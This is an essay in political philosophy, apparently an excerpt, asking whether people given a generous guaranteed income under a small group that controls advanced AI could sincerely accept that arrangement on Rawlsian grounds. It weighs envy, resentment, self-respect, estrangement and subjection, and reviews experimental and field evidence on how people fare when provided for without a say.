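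The strains of commitment therefore affect the controllers in Society B as well as the worst off. Each party has to ask whether the person it represents, if she became a controller, would keep paying for the rest of her life when nobody could make her. Some people surely would, but the controllers who come after her would also have to keep paying.

Suppose each change of controllers carries a 5% chance that the new group ends the payments for good. The chance that the payments end within 20 changes is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

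| Chance that payments end at each change | After 5 changes | After 20 changes | After 100 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

These risk figures are invented, and real risks would not stay constant. If power changed hands every 25 years, 20 changes would take 500 years. The tenant himself would probably be fine, but his distant descendants probably would not, and the arrangement is supposed to last for them too.

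The controllers' risk of losing power could fall over time because they would have strong reason to reduce it. They would have much less reason to reduce the risk that the payments stop. If the controllers lived for centuries, power would change hands less often, but the payments would then depend on the same few people never changing their minds.

Voters break promises too, and a future majority in Society A might cut the incomes of the poor. The poor could then organise, find allies and win the money back at a later election. In Society B, a similar cut would last until the controllers chose to reverse it.

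### An AI that enforces the promise

Acemoglu's problem arises because no outside agency can hold the powerful to their word. The defender can reply, as earlier rulers could not, that perhaps AI could be that agency. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with conflicting values could design AI systems around a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes treaties between countries that would work this way. Similarly, before anyone handed over control of AI, the public could insist on a system that pays everyone 120 and that the controllers cannot change.

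The public would have to insist on its terms early. Two countries negotiating a treaty both have armies, but the tenant and his neighbours have bargaining power only until the controllers take over. After that, they would have to accept whatever system the controllers chose to build.

Someone would also have to check that the system does what the controllers say, since developers might have hidden other loyalties inside it. MacAskill's treaties depend on future advances in reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. The tenant can't do this checking himself, so he would need expert inspectors who have access to the most powerful systems and whom the controllers can't dismiss.

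Even if the system passed inspection, the promise would still depend on the controllers' goodwill if they could override it. If they could not, the tenant's income might be safer than many pensions today. The controllers would also have less than full control of AI, because they could no longer decide how to use the output that funds the payments.

Even then, the tenant could not correct the terms. The designers would have to say what an income of 120 should buy in a future with goods that nobody has invented yet, and they might get it wrong. If the system interpreted the promise itself, he could not appeal against its interpretation or replace the system.

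An AI that could force the controllers to pay could also force them to hold elections. Finnveden and colleagues note that a very stable institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. A defender of the arrangement who relies on such an AI therefore can't claim that people must choose between secure payments and a say. She has to explain why the controllers should bind themselves to keep paying but not to leave office when they lose a vote.

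## Is the strain resentment or something deeper?

Suppose the controllers do bind themselves to pay, so that the tenant's 120 is as safe as any income can be, and he still finds the agreement hard to live by. If he merely dislikes seeing others do better, he may need to get over it, but if he lacks something he needs, he may have good reason to refuse the terms. His trouble might be envy, resentment, a loss of self-respect, estrangement from society's principles, or subjection to other people's power. For each of these, we can ask whether larger payments would cure it, and whether it gives the party that represents him a reason to refuse the agreement or only a reason to expect unrest.

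### Envy

Rawls defines envy as hostility towards other people's greater good even though their good fortune takes nothing away from us. An envious person would give up something of his own to make them worse off. The tenant, for example, would be envious if he accepted 110 instead of 120 just to see each controller's income cut from 96 million to 1,000. Admiring a neighbour's happy marriage is not envy in this sense, and neither is working harder to have what she has.

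Rawls thinks envy is most likely to turn hostile under three conditions. People doubt their own worth and their ability to do anything worthwhile. Their way of life often gives them painful reminders of how much less they have. And they see no constructive choice, only harming the better off or apathy.

Society B could do fairly well on the first two. The tenant may be confident as a father and amateur cellist. He may also rarely think about the controllers, since people mostly compare themselves with others in similar positions. A thousand controllers among eight billion people could also live almost out of sight. But he has few constructive alternatives, because he can't work his way into the group or vote to change its position.

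Raising an envious man's income from 120 to 1,200 might not console him, because each controller would still be 80,000 times as rich as he is, down from 800,000 times. Sharing everything equally would work better, and it would cost the controllers only the 12 they keep for each recipient. Everyone could then have about 132. No one would have reason to envy the controllers' wealth, but they would still control AI.

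Envy gives the parties little reason to refuse, because Rawls assumes that they don't feel it. He considers it only afterwards, to check whether a society built on the chosen principles would produce too much envy to work. He makes an exception for what he calls excusable envy, which arises when a gap wounds someone's self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect him to feel otherwise. But in that case the parties are protecting his self-respect.

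The tenant might envy the controllers' yachts, but by Rawls's definition, wanting a share of their power is not envy, although a defender of Society B might call it that too. Rawls answers a similar charge from conservative writers who think that envy lies behind the demand for equality. He suggests that people in some poor peasant societies believe the total amount of wealth is fixed, so that one family's gain is another's loss, and that their apparent envy may be resentment, justified or not. Control of AI really is limited in this way, because if the controllers have the last word, the tenant does not.

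### Resentment

For Rawls, resentment is a moral feeling. Someone who resents having less must be ready to explain why the institutions are unjust or how other people have wronged him. The explanation can be wrong, since a person who mistakenly believes that his brother cheated him still resents his brother. Two completely selfish people can be furious with each other after a double-cross, but neither can resent it, because neither accepts a principle that the other has broken.

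People sometimes claim to resent an injustice when they are really envious. Rawls suggests telling the two apart by seeing whether they apply the same principle where they would lose by it. Suppose the controllers offer the tenant a place in their group. His complaint was probably about principle if he replies that his neighbours still have no say, but probably not if he drops it.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that we care a great deal about the attitudes people show in how they treat us. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives me reason to resent him. On this view, the tenant may seem to have nothing to resent, since the controllers wish him well and pay him generously.

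But Strawson also described the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train rather than argue with. A nurse may have to take this attitude towards a delirious patient, and she may do it kindly. The controllers could take it towards billions of sane adults. They might study what keeps the tenant healthy and calm without having to convince him of anything, and he could resent that even though nobody wishes him harm.

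If he thinks the controllers have wronged him by keeping too much money, larger payments would put that right, but they would not help if he objects to how the controllers manage him. Whether his resentment gives the parties a reason to refuse depends on whether Society B really wrongs him, which is the question in dispute.

### Loss of self-respect

As Rawls defines it, self-respect includes a secure belief that one's aims are worth pursuing and confidence in one's ability to pursue them. He calls it perhaps the most important primary good because without it "nothing may seem worth doing". People get it from activities that use their abilities in interesting ways, and from the appreciation of people they respect.

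The tenant can have both in Society B. He practises the cello and plays in an amateur orchestra whose other members are glad to have him. Rawls thinks it is normally enough for each person to belong to at least one group that values what he does, so the orchestra doesn't have to be good. Shame also depends on what people are trying to do. Someone who never wanted to be a musician is not ashamed of having no ear for music, and a tenant who never wanted to take part in politics may not be ashamed that he can't.

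But Rawls also ties self-respect to equal citizenship. Someone who accepted less than equal liberty would weaken his political position and let society mark him publicly as inferior. Rawls expects people to find this much harder to accept than a gap in income. He also sees an advantage in basing status on rights, because everyone can have an equal vote. If status depended on relative income, one person could rise only when another fell.

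Society B therefore leaves the tenant his orchestra but takes away his public standing. The harm would vary, and might be slight for a man who lives for music but severe for the frustrated organiser.

More money would buy a better cello but would not change his rank. A defender could still try to compensate for the loss with money, since Rawls allows that the index of how well off people are could in theory include self-respect. She might propose paying the tenant 150 if a lower rank is as bad for him as losing 30. This could work for a small loss. But money is useful mainly to people who have aims they care about, so someone who has stopped believing in his aims gains little from more of it.

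Rawls says the parties would want to avoid conditions that undermine self-respect "at almost any cost". This gives them a reason to refuse the agreement even if no unrest would follow. People who think nothing is worth doing are unlikely to riot. But this reason is only as strong as the evidence that Society B would undermine people's self-respect in this way.

### Estrangement

A person can respect himself and still feel that his society's principles have little to do with him. In describing withdrawal, Rawls writes that "those principles are not ours". Hegel called the opposite condition reconciliation. As Rawls explains it, reconciled people affirm their social world and are not merely resigned to it, because they have come to see its institutions as rational. Rawls warns that philosophers who aim at reconciliation can end up defending an unjust status quo.

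Michael Hardimon, in *Hegel's Social Philosophy* (1994), explains reconciliation as being at home in the social world. This differs from feeling at home, since people can feel comfortable in a society that stunts them, or ill at ease in one that doesn't. A society is a home if its institutions let people realise themselves both as individuals and as members of society. The tenant can do much of this through his family and his orchestra, but he has no part in running the institution that shapes nearly everything else in his life.

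Hegel thought people could be at home in their society without an equal vote. He defended a constitutional monarchy in which farmers and tradesmen took part in politics through their estates and corporations. A defender of the agreement could argue from this that the tenant needs much less than an equal say. But Hegel's monarch governed through laws and ministers, and the estates had a settled role in legislation. The tenant has no comparable role in decisions about AI.

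Rawls also distinguishes social cooperation from activity that an absolute central authority coordinates by giving orders. People who cooperate follow public rules that they accept as appropriate. AI might coordinate harvests, trains and hospitals in Society B extremely well, and the tenant would benefit, but he would not be cooperating, in Rawls's sense, with the people who control it.

Larger payments would not cure estrangement, because they would not make the tenant feel like one of the owners. A shared principle that explained the payments might do more. The parties have a direct reason to refuse an agreement that would estrange the tenant, because he must affirm society's principles to keep it, and an estranged person cannot. But this hardly explains why he can't accept those principles as his own if the arrangement brings him 80 more than he would have in Society A.

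### Subjection

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. Pettit thinks a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on the master's continued goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. The tenant is much freer than a slave, but for anything that AI affects, he depends on the controllers' goodwill in a similar way.

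The tenant's position may also be less degrading than a household slave's. Rawls worries that large differences in status encourage servility on one side and arrogance on the other. A slave has to watch his master's moods, but the tenant has probably never met any of the controllers, so he can be under their power without having to flatter them.

A well-known problem for Pettit's view is that if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, everybody dominates everybody else, since my neighbours could always band together and overpower me. Niko Kolodny's account in *The Pecking Order* (2024) may avoid this problem. He argues that people have an objection to being set beneath someone else in a social hierarchy, and that fair shares and natural rights are not enough to explain it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a hierarchy consists of unequal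 power, authority or regard. The controllers stand above the tenant in this kind of hierarchy, while my neighbours don't stand above me just because they might one day form a mob.

An earlier article, *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny 2022), describes the objection as one against being inferior to another "natural individual", so it would apply to control by a thousand people. Someone who objected to rule by AI systems that nobody controlled might need a different argument.

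The tenant could have this complaint even if nobody looked down on him. Suppose he believes for twenty years that an elected parliament controls AI, then discovers that the controllers made every decision regardless of how parliament voted. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere discusses this kind of hidden inferiority and suggests that people would sometimes complain about the years before the discovery too. Since nobody had recognised the tenant as inferior during those years, he would be complaining about the unequal power itself.

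Kolodny calls his view a conjecture. He believes that rights against invasion and people's interest in a better life leave a "stubborn residue" of political claims unexplained, and that a claim against inferiority explains that residue. He describes the case as cumulative and asks doubtful readers to work through several examples before they decide. According to the review, anyone who rejects the idea would have to give up many deeply held convictions. The argument is serious, but it will not persuade someone who can explain those convictions another way or is willing to drop them.

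Larger payments would not end the tenant's subjection, and they would give the controllers more to take away. His subjection also gives the parties a reason to refuse the agreement, even if he never becomes angry. Being in that position is not itself a strain, but it makes the agreement hard to keep because he would have to affirm that it is just for the controllers to hold power over him permanently without having to answer to him. Someone who considers himself their equal would find that hard to say sincerely.

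### How the explanations compare

| What the tenant suffers | Would larger payments cure it? | Does it give a reason to refuse, or only predict unrest? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envy | Only if they greatly narrow the gap | Mostly predicts unrest |
| Resentment | Only if the size of the payments is the wrong he resents | Gives a reason only if there is a real wrong |
| Loss of self-respect | Not if it comes from his public rank | Gives a reason, if the loss is likely |
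| Estrangement | No, though a shared principle behind them might | Gives a reason, but leaves its cause unexplained |
| Subjection | No | Gives a reason, even if he stays calm |

We can test whether the strain is deeper than resentment by removing the usual grounds for resentment. Suppose the controllers live on 132 like everyone else, were chosen by a fair lottery so that nobody thinks they are better than the tenant, and politely explain their decisions to him and listen to his replies. He has almost nothing left to envy, and nobody has insulted him. But the controllers still decide what AI tutors will teach his daughter, and nobody outside the group, including him, will ever be able to stop them.

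If he still objects, subjection explains his objection better than resentment at any particular treatment does. Resentment can also arise without subjection. A citizen of Society A may deeply resent neighbours who are rude to her and vote to keep her income low, although she has the same say as they do.

This test relies on the reader's own reaction. Someone who finds nothing objectionable once the controllers are modest, polite and chosen by lot will conclude that the strain was only resentment. The remaining objection is also unlikely to provoke as much open anger as an insult or a broken promise.

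### Whether the argument is circular

A sceptic can object that the strain the tenant feels cannot show that Society B is unjust. On Rawls's account, people can resent an arrangement only if they think it breaks a moral principle. If the tenant relies on a principle of equal political liberty, that principle condemns Society B and his resentment adds nothing. If he has no such principle, he is angry rather than resentful.

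The sceptic is right that strain does not show injustice. Many slaveholders were bitter about abolition, but their bitterness did not show that abolition wronged them. But Rawls also uses strain to show that someone could not keep a promise, and that can be true of a person nobody has wronged. A man who is terrified of heights cannot sincerely promise to repair church steeples for the rest of his life, even if the terms are fair.

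The tenant's resentment can still be useful evidence of whether he affirms the principle behind Society B. If he had really accepted it, he would have no grounds to resent controllers who kept to its terms. If he resents them anyway, he no longer affirms the principle, whether or not his resentment is justified.

A former slaveholder may also be unable to honour an agreement on equal liberty. But neither he nor the man who longs to be king can veto such an agreement, because the parties protect the interests people have as free and equal citizens, and power over others is not one of them. The tenant, by contrast, finds Society B hard to bear because he has less than equal standing in it.

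The argument can then go as follows.

1. The parties see that Society B would put nearly everyone permanently under a power that they cannot check. The defender agrees, since this is simply a description of the arrangement.
2. The parties know that the people they represent regard themselves as the equals of anyone who might rule them.
3. They judge that some of these people could not sincerely affirm, for a lifetime, a principle that puts them in that position.
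4. Nobody can therefore accept the principle in good faith without knowing whose place they will occupy, so the parties refuse it.
5. On Rawls's theory, principles that people could not agree to under fair conditions are not principles of justice. The tenant of Society B therefore has something to resent.

This argument is not circular, because injustice appears only in its conclusion. It does assume that people regard themselves as equals, which is both a moral and a factual assumption. But that assumption is weaker than the claim that Society B is unjust, since someone can think himself anyone's equal and still wonder whether to give up his vote for 80 more. The claim that some people could not affirm the principle is about human psychology, and it could be false.

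### Firms, churches and families

Many people live contentedly under power they do not share, which is a reason to doubt that judgement. A nurse takes orders from a manager she did not choose. A monk vows to obey his abbot for life, and may be happier than most voters. Children have no vote on where their family lives, and few think they are oppressed. So subjection alone doesn't make an arrangement impossible to affirm.

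But the nurse can resign, although this may be difficult if her town has only one hospital. Even while she stays, the law limits what her manager can do. He has to pay her, follow safety rules and answer to a court if he breaks them, and his authority over her ends with her shift.

A monk's vow is meant to be permanent, but the police will not bring him back if he leaves. Rawls says that people in a democracy freely accept the authority of churches because heresy and leaving the faith are not crimes. He doesn't mean that believers choose their faith casually. Loyalty and affection may tie the monk strongly to his monastery, but the state lets him decide whether to leave.

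A young child can't leave home, so exit is not always necessary. But a court can take children away from violent parents, and parental authority ends when the child grows up. Good parents spend much of their time preparing the child for that day. The law and the limit on how long parental authority lasts protect the child much as being able to leave protects adults.

Rawls does not ask firms, churches or families to run themselves democratically. He thinks the just institutions around them limit what they can do to their members. He also wants citizens to be equal at what he calls the highest level, from which they can judge whether other inequalities are justified. The nurse and her manager each have one vote when the country elects the legislature that makes employment law. She can accept his higher rank at work partly because he does not outrank her as a citizen.

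Marriage in early nineteenth-century England shows what can happen without these protections. A wife's earnings belonged to her husband, and very few couples could obtain a divorce. Many marriages were still affectionate. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill granted that a good man might rule his household kindly, but he argued that the law had to account for bad men too. A wife whose husband treated her well could agree with Mill that no husband should have such power.

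Society B is closer to that marriage than to the nurse's hospital. Rawls thinks that even in an ordinary country the right to emigrate does not make the state's authority voluntary, because leaving may mean giving up one's language, culture and history. He thinks people can still be free if, on reflection, they accept the principles that guide and moderate political power. To be free in this sense, the tenant would have to accept a principle that places no enforceable limit on how the controllers use AI, apart from whatever protects the payments.

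Kolodny imagines people on the edges of the first kingdoms asking whether concentrated power could be reconciled with the equal standing they had protected until then. Some fled beyond the hinterlands. Others accepted the new terms because soldiers forced them to, or because they had no alternative. If a few people controlled advanced AI worldwide, the worst off would have nowhere to flee.

The defender could propose that the controllers set aside a region with its own government and its own advanced AI, and let anyone move there. Or the controllers could accept a court that could overrule them and whose judges they could not dismiss. Either change would make the tenant's position much more like the nurse's, but the controllers would no longer have sole control of advanced AI.

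## What does the evidence show about people provided for without a say?

Nobody has tested Society B, because no experiment could pay people generously for life, exclude them permanently from power and then survey their grandchildren. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games that last an hour or two, a field experiment in Indonesian villages, the oil monarchies of the Gulf, Canadian communities that run their own affairs to different degrees, and trials that gave people cash. All of it bears only indirectly on the claim the argument needs, that some people could not sincerely affirm, for a lifetime, a principle that leaves them without a say.

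Hostile strain is easier to detect than withdrawal, because people protest, sabotage things or refuse to obey. Withdrawn people are hard to tell from contented ones, because both obey and keep quiet.

### Working under somebody else's rule

In the experiment closest to this question, people did paid work under a redistribution rule that either they or the experimenters had picked. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported it in *Choosing Justice in Experimental Democracies with Production* (1990) and gave the details in their book *Choosing Justice* (1992).

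Eighteen groups of five discussed how to distribute income before anyone knew who would earn most, and then chose a rule. The most popular rule was to maximize average income while letting nobody fall below a guaranteed floor, which is close to the economic part of restricted utility. Ten other groups had no discussion or choice. The experimenters announced a rule of this kind to them, with a floor equivalent to $9,900 a year.

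Everyone then corrected spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons and earned money for each mistake they found. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the people above the floor and topped up the people below it. The table gives the average number of corrections per person.

| | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topped up, group chose the rule | 3.66 | 5.42 |
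| Topped up, experimenters imposed it | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| Taxed, group chose the rule | 7.51 | 8.32 |
| Taxed, experimenters imposed it | 7.52 | 8.17 |

The taxpayers worked about equally hard whether or not their groups had chosen the rule. The people who received top-ups started at similar levels, but by the last round those whose groups had chosen the rule were correcting 77% more mistakes than those who had to accept it. The recipients who had to accept it most resemble the tenant, since they lived partly on transfers under terms somebody else had set. Nobody rebelled, so the strain, if there was any, was something like withdrawal.

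But the recipients' low output does not mean they rejected the rule. Of the 50 people in the groups without a choice, 25 ranked the guaranteed floor first before the announcement and 25 did so after it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also found no significant loss of support during the three rounds of work. For Rawls, keeping an agreement means affirming its principles, and this evidence suggests that people can go on preferring a principle they had no part in choosing.

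Satisfaction is harder to interpret. Before the first round, people who had chosen their rule gave it an average rating of 3.94, and people who had not gave it 3.33. After the last round the ratings were 3.90 and 3.60, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suggest that experience of the rule won over the people who had not chosen it. That would support the case for Society B, but only 15 people in the groups without a choice gave the early rating, while 42 gave the later one, so part of the rise may be due to who answered.

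The groups that were given no choice also had no discussion, and people who have talked may work harder simply because they have come to like each other. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that liking each other should have raised everyone's output from the first round, whereas the difference appeared later and only among recipients. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who has met the people paying his top-up might start to feel he owes them an effort only after taking their money a few times.

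The comparison has other weaknesses. It rests on 38 recipients in one condition and 21 in the other, and the groups that chose a rule did not all pick exactly the same one. Whether somebody counted as a recipient also depended on how much they produced over all three rounds, so a person who stopped trying was more likely to be counted as one.

Among 100 people for whom there were data, output rose from 5.42 to 6.92 for those who personally favoured the rule in force and fell slightly, from 5.24 to 5.03, for those who preferred another. People who believe in a rule may work well under it whoever chose it, so the defender could hope to persuade the tenant that Society B's principle is right. The experiment does not show how easy this persuasion would be when the rule is permanent and concerns who holds power.

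### A rule chosen by vote or by a computer

People who choose a rule may already differ from people who don't, so the choosing may not be what makes them behave differently. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated.

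Two players who cooperated got 50 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60 and left the other with 10, and if both defected they got 40 each. After ten rounds, each group of four voted on whether to cut the defector's 60 points to 48, in effect a fine. A computer then determined at random whether the votes counted. If they didn't, it also determined at random whether the fine was introduced. The players learned whether the fine applied and whether their vote or the computer had decided this.

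Because everyone had voted on the fine, the experimenters could compare people who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for it, 82% cooperated in the next round if the group's vote had introduced the fine, but only 58% did if the computer had introduced the same fine. The gap lasted through all ten remaining rounds, ranging from about 20 to 32 percentage points, although it was not statistically reliable in every round.

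People who had voted against the fine, however, cooperated at about the same rate in the next round whether the vote (41%) or the computer (42%) had imposed it. Only 17 of them had lost the vote, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to doubt that having a say would make every loser in Society A accept the result. This matters for Rawls's test, which is about the people who do worst, because the benefit of voting in this experiment went mainly to those who got their way.

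Sessions lasted little more than half an hour, and the extra 10 points for betraying a cooperator were worth 20 cents. The computer is also a poor stand-in for the controllers, because players who lost their say to a random draw did not come under another person's power. If Kolodny is right that people object to being beneath other people, the experiment leaves out the part of the tenant's position that should trouble him most.

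### When choosing makes no difference

Choosing does not always help. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) gave 216 University of York students the dull task of adding up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes while free to browse the internet. Each student earned either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups of three voted on the payment scheme, and a computer picked one for the others.

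There was no clear evidence that voting made people work harder. Under payment by results, students in groups that had voted for it gave nearly seven more correct answers than students on whom the computer had imposed it. But people who are good at sums tend to vote for payment by results, so the groups that adopted it had more of them. After adjusting for this, the figures were 44.56 and 41.03 correct answers, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). With the flat fee, the groups that had voted gave about two fewer correct answers, which was also well within the range of chance.

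Choosing may still have had an effect. The 3.53-answer difference had a standard error of 2.82, so a conventional 95% range runs from about 2 answers fewer to about 9 more, which is compatible with an improvement of a fifth. The paper also reanalysed the Brown experiment with its new method and still found an effect of about 13 percentage points (p = 0.04).

Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that choosing may matter only when people's results depend on what others do. The payoffs in the Brown game support this. If a player under the fine thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) to her and defecting is worth 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Cooperating is worth more only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94%. She therefore needs to be almost certain that the other player will cooperate, and a rule that the group has adopted together may give her that confidence.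 In York, nobody's pay depended on anyone else's sums, so participants didn't need such confidence in each other.

If that is the whole explanation, players trust each other less under an imposed rule but don't resent it, and the Brown result would not be evidence that people find exclusion hard to bear. The tenant gets his 120 whatever his neighbours do, so he is more like a student in York than a student at Brown.

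That reading seems too simple, because groups whose votes the computer had ignored played no differently when the experimenters told them whether a majority had favoured the fine. Adopting the rule together seems to have had an effect that knowing most of the others wanted it did not, either by leading people to expect more cooperation or by making them feel that the rule was theirs. Rawls thinks people in withdrawal lack something close to that feeling.

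### Being heard, and voting on small things

Some evidence suggests that it would help if the controllers consulted people, even without giving them a say. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, had students do a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards judged it fairer than those who never spoke did.

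So people may value being heard even when they know it will change nothing, perhaps because they take it as a sign that somebody thinks they are worth listening to. A world assembly that the controllers listened to politely might therefore reduce both resentment and withdrawal. But the students gave their views on a single short task, so they did not experience speaking at every session for thirty years without ever changing a decision.

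Villagers in Indonesia had more at stake. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) describes an experiment in 49 villages that were due to receive development projects such as roads, sanitation and water supplies. The experiment randomly assigned some villages to choose their projects at meetings of representatives and others to choose by direct vote. About 80% of villagers voted in the direct-vote villages, roughly twenty times as many as usually came to meetings.

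The two methods led to broadly similar projects, yet villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with theirs. They also knew more about the projects, expected more benefit from them and said they were more willing to contribute. The roads were much the same, so their quality can't explain the difference. All the villages were getting something they needed, but people who had helped choose it seem to have regarded it more as their own.

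This is the best evidence outside a laboratory that a say reduces withdrawal, but it has limits. Villagers could say they were willing to contribute without contributing anything. The villages were poor, and people who badly need clean water may care about a vote on it for reasons that would not apply at 120. Even the villages without a direct vote had representatives, so the experiment compares more participation with less. If the tenant is worse placed than any of these villagers, he might be more dissatisfied than they were, but nobody has measured this.

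A defender of the arrangement could argue that if voting raises satisfaction so much while hardly changing the result, the controllers could let every district vote on its parks, its festivals and the colour of its buses. The controllers would give up nothing that matters to them, and Olken's results suggest that people would like their surroundings better. It is less clear that people would feel better about the decisions they couldn't vote on. Voting on local matters may remind them that nobody asked them what AI tutors should teach their children.

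### Whether the people with power keep the agreement

The tenant's comfort depends on the controllers. In *The social contract in the lab*, Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi recruited 332 students in Milan and Trento and put some of them in a position a little like the tenant's. In each group of four, three players could each claim 15, 18 or 20 of the group's 60 tokens, which were worth 50 cents each. The fourth had no power and received whatever remained, which was 15 tokens if the others all claimed 15 and nothing if they all claimed 20.

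When the students simply played the game, about 74% of the powerful players claimed 20, and fewer than 5% claimed 15. In other sessions, the groups first had to agree on a division before they knew who would have power, as in a crude version of the original position. All 69 groups agreed, and 63 chose equal shares. Nothing enforced the agreement, so players could still claim whatever they liked once they knew their roles.

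After making an agreement, only 37% claimed the maximum, and 46% claimed 15. The promise had a considerable effect, even though the players were anonymous and the person they had promised to treat fairly could do nothing to them. But about half of the powerful players broke it within the same session, when the most they could gain was five tokens, or €2.50.

The players who kept their word mostly expected the others to do so too. In further sessions, the experimenters moved one of the powerful players into a different group after the agreement. Compliance fell to 39% when the others did not know what the newcomer's old group had agreed, and to 44% when they did. Agreeing to the same rule in separate groups apparently led to somewhat less compliance than agreeing to it together.

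The controllers' successors would be in much the same position as the newcomer, since they would inherit a promise that other people had made. But the drop was small, and the students had known each other only as anonymous voters. Real controllers would have reputations to lose, but also many years in which to change their minds. The experiment shows almost nothing about the tenant, because the powerless player makes no decision and nobody recorded whether he was bitter, resigned or indifferent. It is evidence about how hard the better off find it to keep an agreement, and only indirectly about either form of strain among the worst off.

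### Rich monarchies

Several Gulf states distribute oil and gas revenue to their citizens through public jobs, subsidies and free services, but give them little political power. They have done so for decades, so they offer better evidence of the long-term effects than any laboratory experiment.

Bahrain in 2011 is a clear case of hostile strain that a payment did not prevent. On 11 February, three days before a planned day of protest, the king promised every Bahraini family 1,000 dinars, then about $2,650. Tens of thousands of people joined the protests anyway, many of them demanding an elected government. In March, forces from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates entered the country, and the Bahraini government cleared the main protest camp.

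But Bahrain is poorer in oil than most of its neighbours, and its rulers did not treat everyone alike. The ruling family is Sunni, most citizens were Shia, and many Shia complained of discrimination in housing and in jobs, especially in the security forces. Using a mass political survey he had carried out there before the uprising, the political scientist Justin Gengler argued in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015) that the state was unwilling to offer all citizens the same bargain, and that some citizens were unwilling to accept it. The unequal offer limits what we can learn from Bahrain about Society B, where everyone outside the controllers' group receives the same 120. Some citizens' unwillingness to accept the bargain suggests that the usual theory of oil states, in which rulers buy acquiescence with revenue, leaves out much of what people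 care about.

Citizens of Qatar and the Emirates were richer than Bahrain's and had no more say in government, but neither country had a mass uprising in 2011. A defender of the agreement can reasonably cite them as places where people who are well provided for seem to tolerate exclusion from power.

It is hard to know how far their quiet reflects contentment. When 133 people in the Emirates signed a petition in March 2011 for a fully elected parliament with real powers, the authorities arrested several activists within weeks. The arrests may have deterred others from speaking out. Citizens of both countries are also a small minority among foreign workers, who have fewer rights and usually much less money. Unlike the tenant, who ranks above nobody, a Qatari without a vote still ranks above most of the people he meets.

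Kuwait makes protest look like an even less reliable measure. In 2011 and 2012 its citizens had an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws, and they protested more than Qataris did. People with some power may protest because they think it will work. If so, neither the tenant's silence nor demonstrations in Society A would be good evidence of whether people affirm the arrangement they live under.

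### Self-government and suicide

Withdrawal might show in people's private lives before it shows in politics. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde (1998) compared youth suicide rates in nearly 200 indigenous communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. Many communities had no youth suicides in that period, and a small number accounted for most of the deaths.

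They then recorded which of six features each community had: a degree of self-government, a long-standing claim to its land, places set aside for cultural activities, and control over its schools, over its health services, and over its police and fire services. Communities with more of these features had lower rates of youth suicide, and those with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government had the strongest association with lower rates.

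The study can't establish that control over common affairs protects young people from despair, though such a finding would be serious evidence for Rawls's link between equal citizenship and self-respect. Nobody assigned self-government at random, and communities with trusted leaders and strong families may be better able both to win it and to look after their young people. Many of the communities were also small, so one or two deaths could change a rate sharply. Finally, the six features mix political control with cultural life, and the tenant could keep his language, his festivals and his cello without having any political control.

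The history also differs, because these communities had lost land and children to a state that tried to suppress their way of life, and many were poor. They were not generously provided for, so the study does not show whether a secure income of 120 would have offset the lack of control. It does give a reason to look for harms of exclusion that a count of riots would miss.

### Money without any change in power

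Trials that give people cash have the opposite limitation. They change people's incomes but not their right to vote, so they can't show what it is like to have no say. They can test Rawls's related worry about welfare-state capitalism, that people who depend on payments will stop taking part in public life.

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran one of the largest such trials. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments had little effect on political views or participation. The recipients did not become noticeably more passive or more loyal to the system.

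Finland's government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they looked for work. In a phone survey towards the end, recipients reported somewhat more trust in other people, the courts and politicians than a comparison group. That would suggest they felt less estranged, but only about 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group responded, and people who felt well treated may have been more willing to take part.

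Both results are evidence against the idea that living on payments in itself makes people withdraw. But recipients in both countries could vote for the governments that set the terms of public support, and the payments were temporary and too small to live on comfortably. Finns may have trusted their politicians a little more partly because they could vote them out.

Asking people what they want from AI gives only a rough idea of how they would feel about Society B. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 55% of American adults wanted more control over the use of AI in their own lives. This shows that many people are uneasy about having too little control, but the question was about their own lives rather than who should govern the technology, and it did not mention giving anything up in return. Someone who wants more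 control might still give it up for three times her income.

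## If people grew content, would the objection disappear?

Someone who had grown up in Society B might answer Pew's question differently. Suppose the tenant has a younger daughter, Nora, born five years after the controllers took over. At thirty she lives on her 120, studies moths and has plenty of friends. She has never voted, and neither has anyone she knows under fifty. When a friend asks whether she would like a say in how the controllers use AI, she says she is happy with things as they are.

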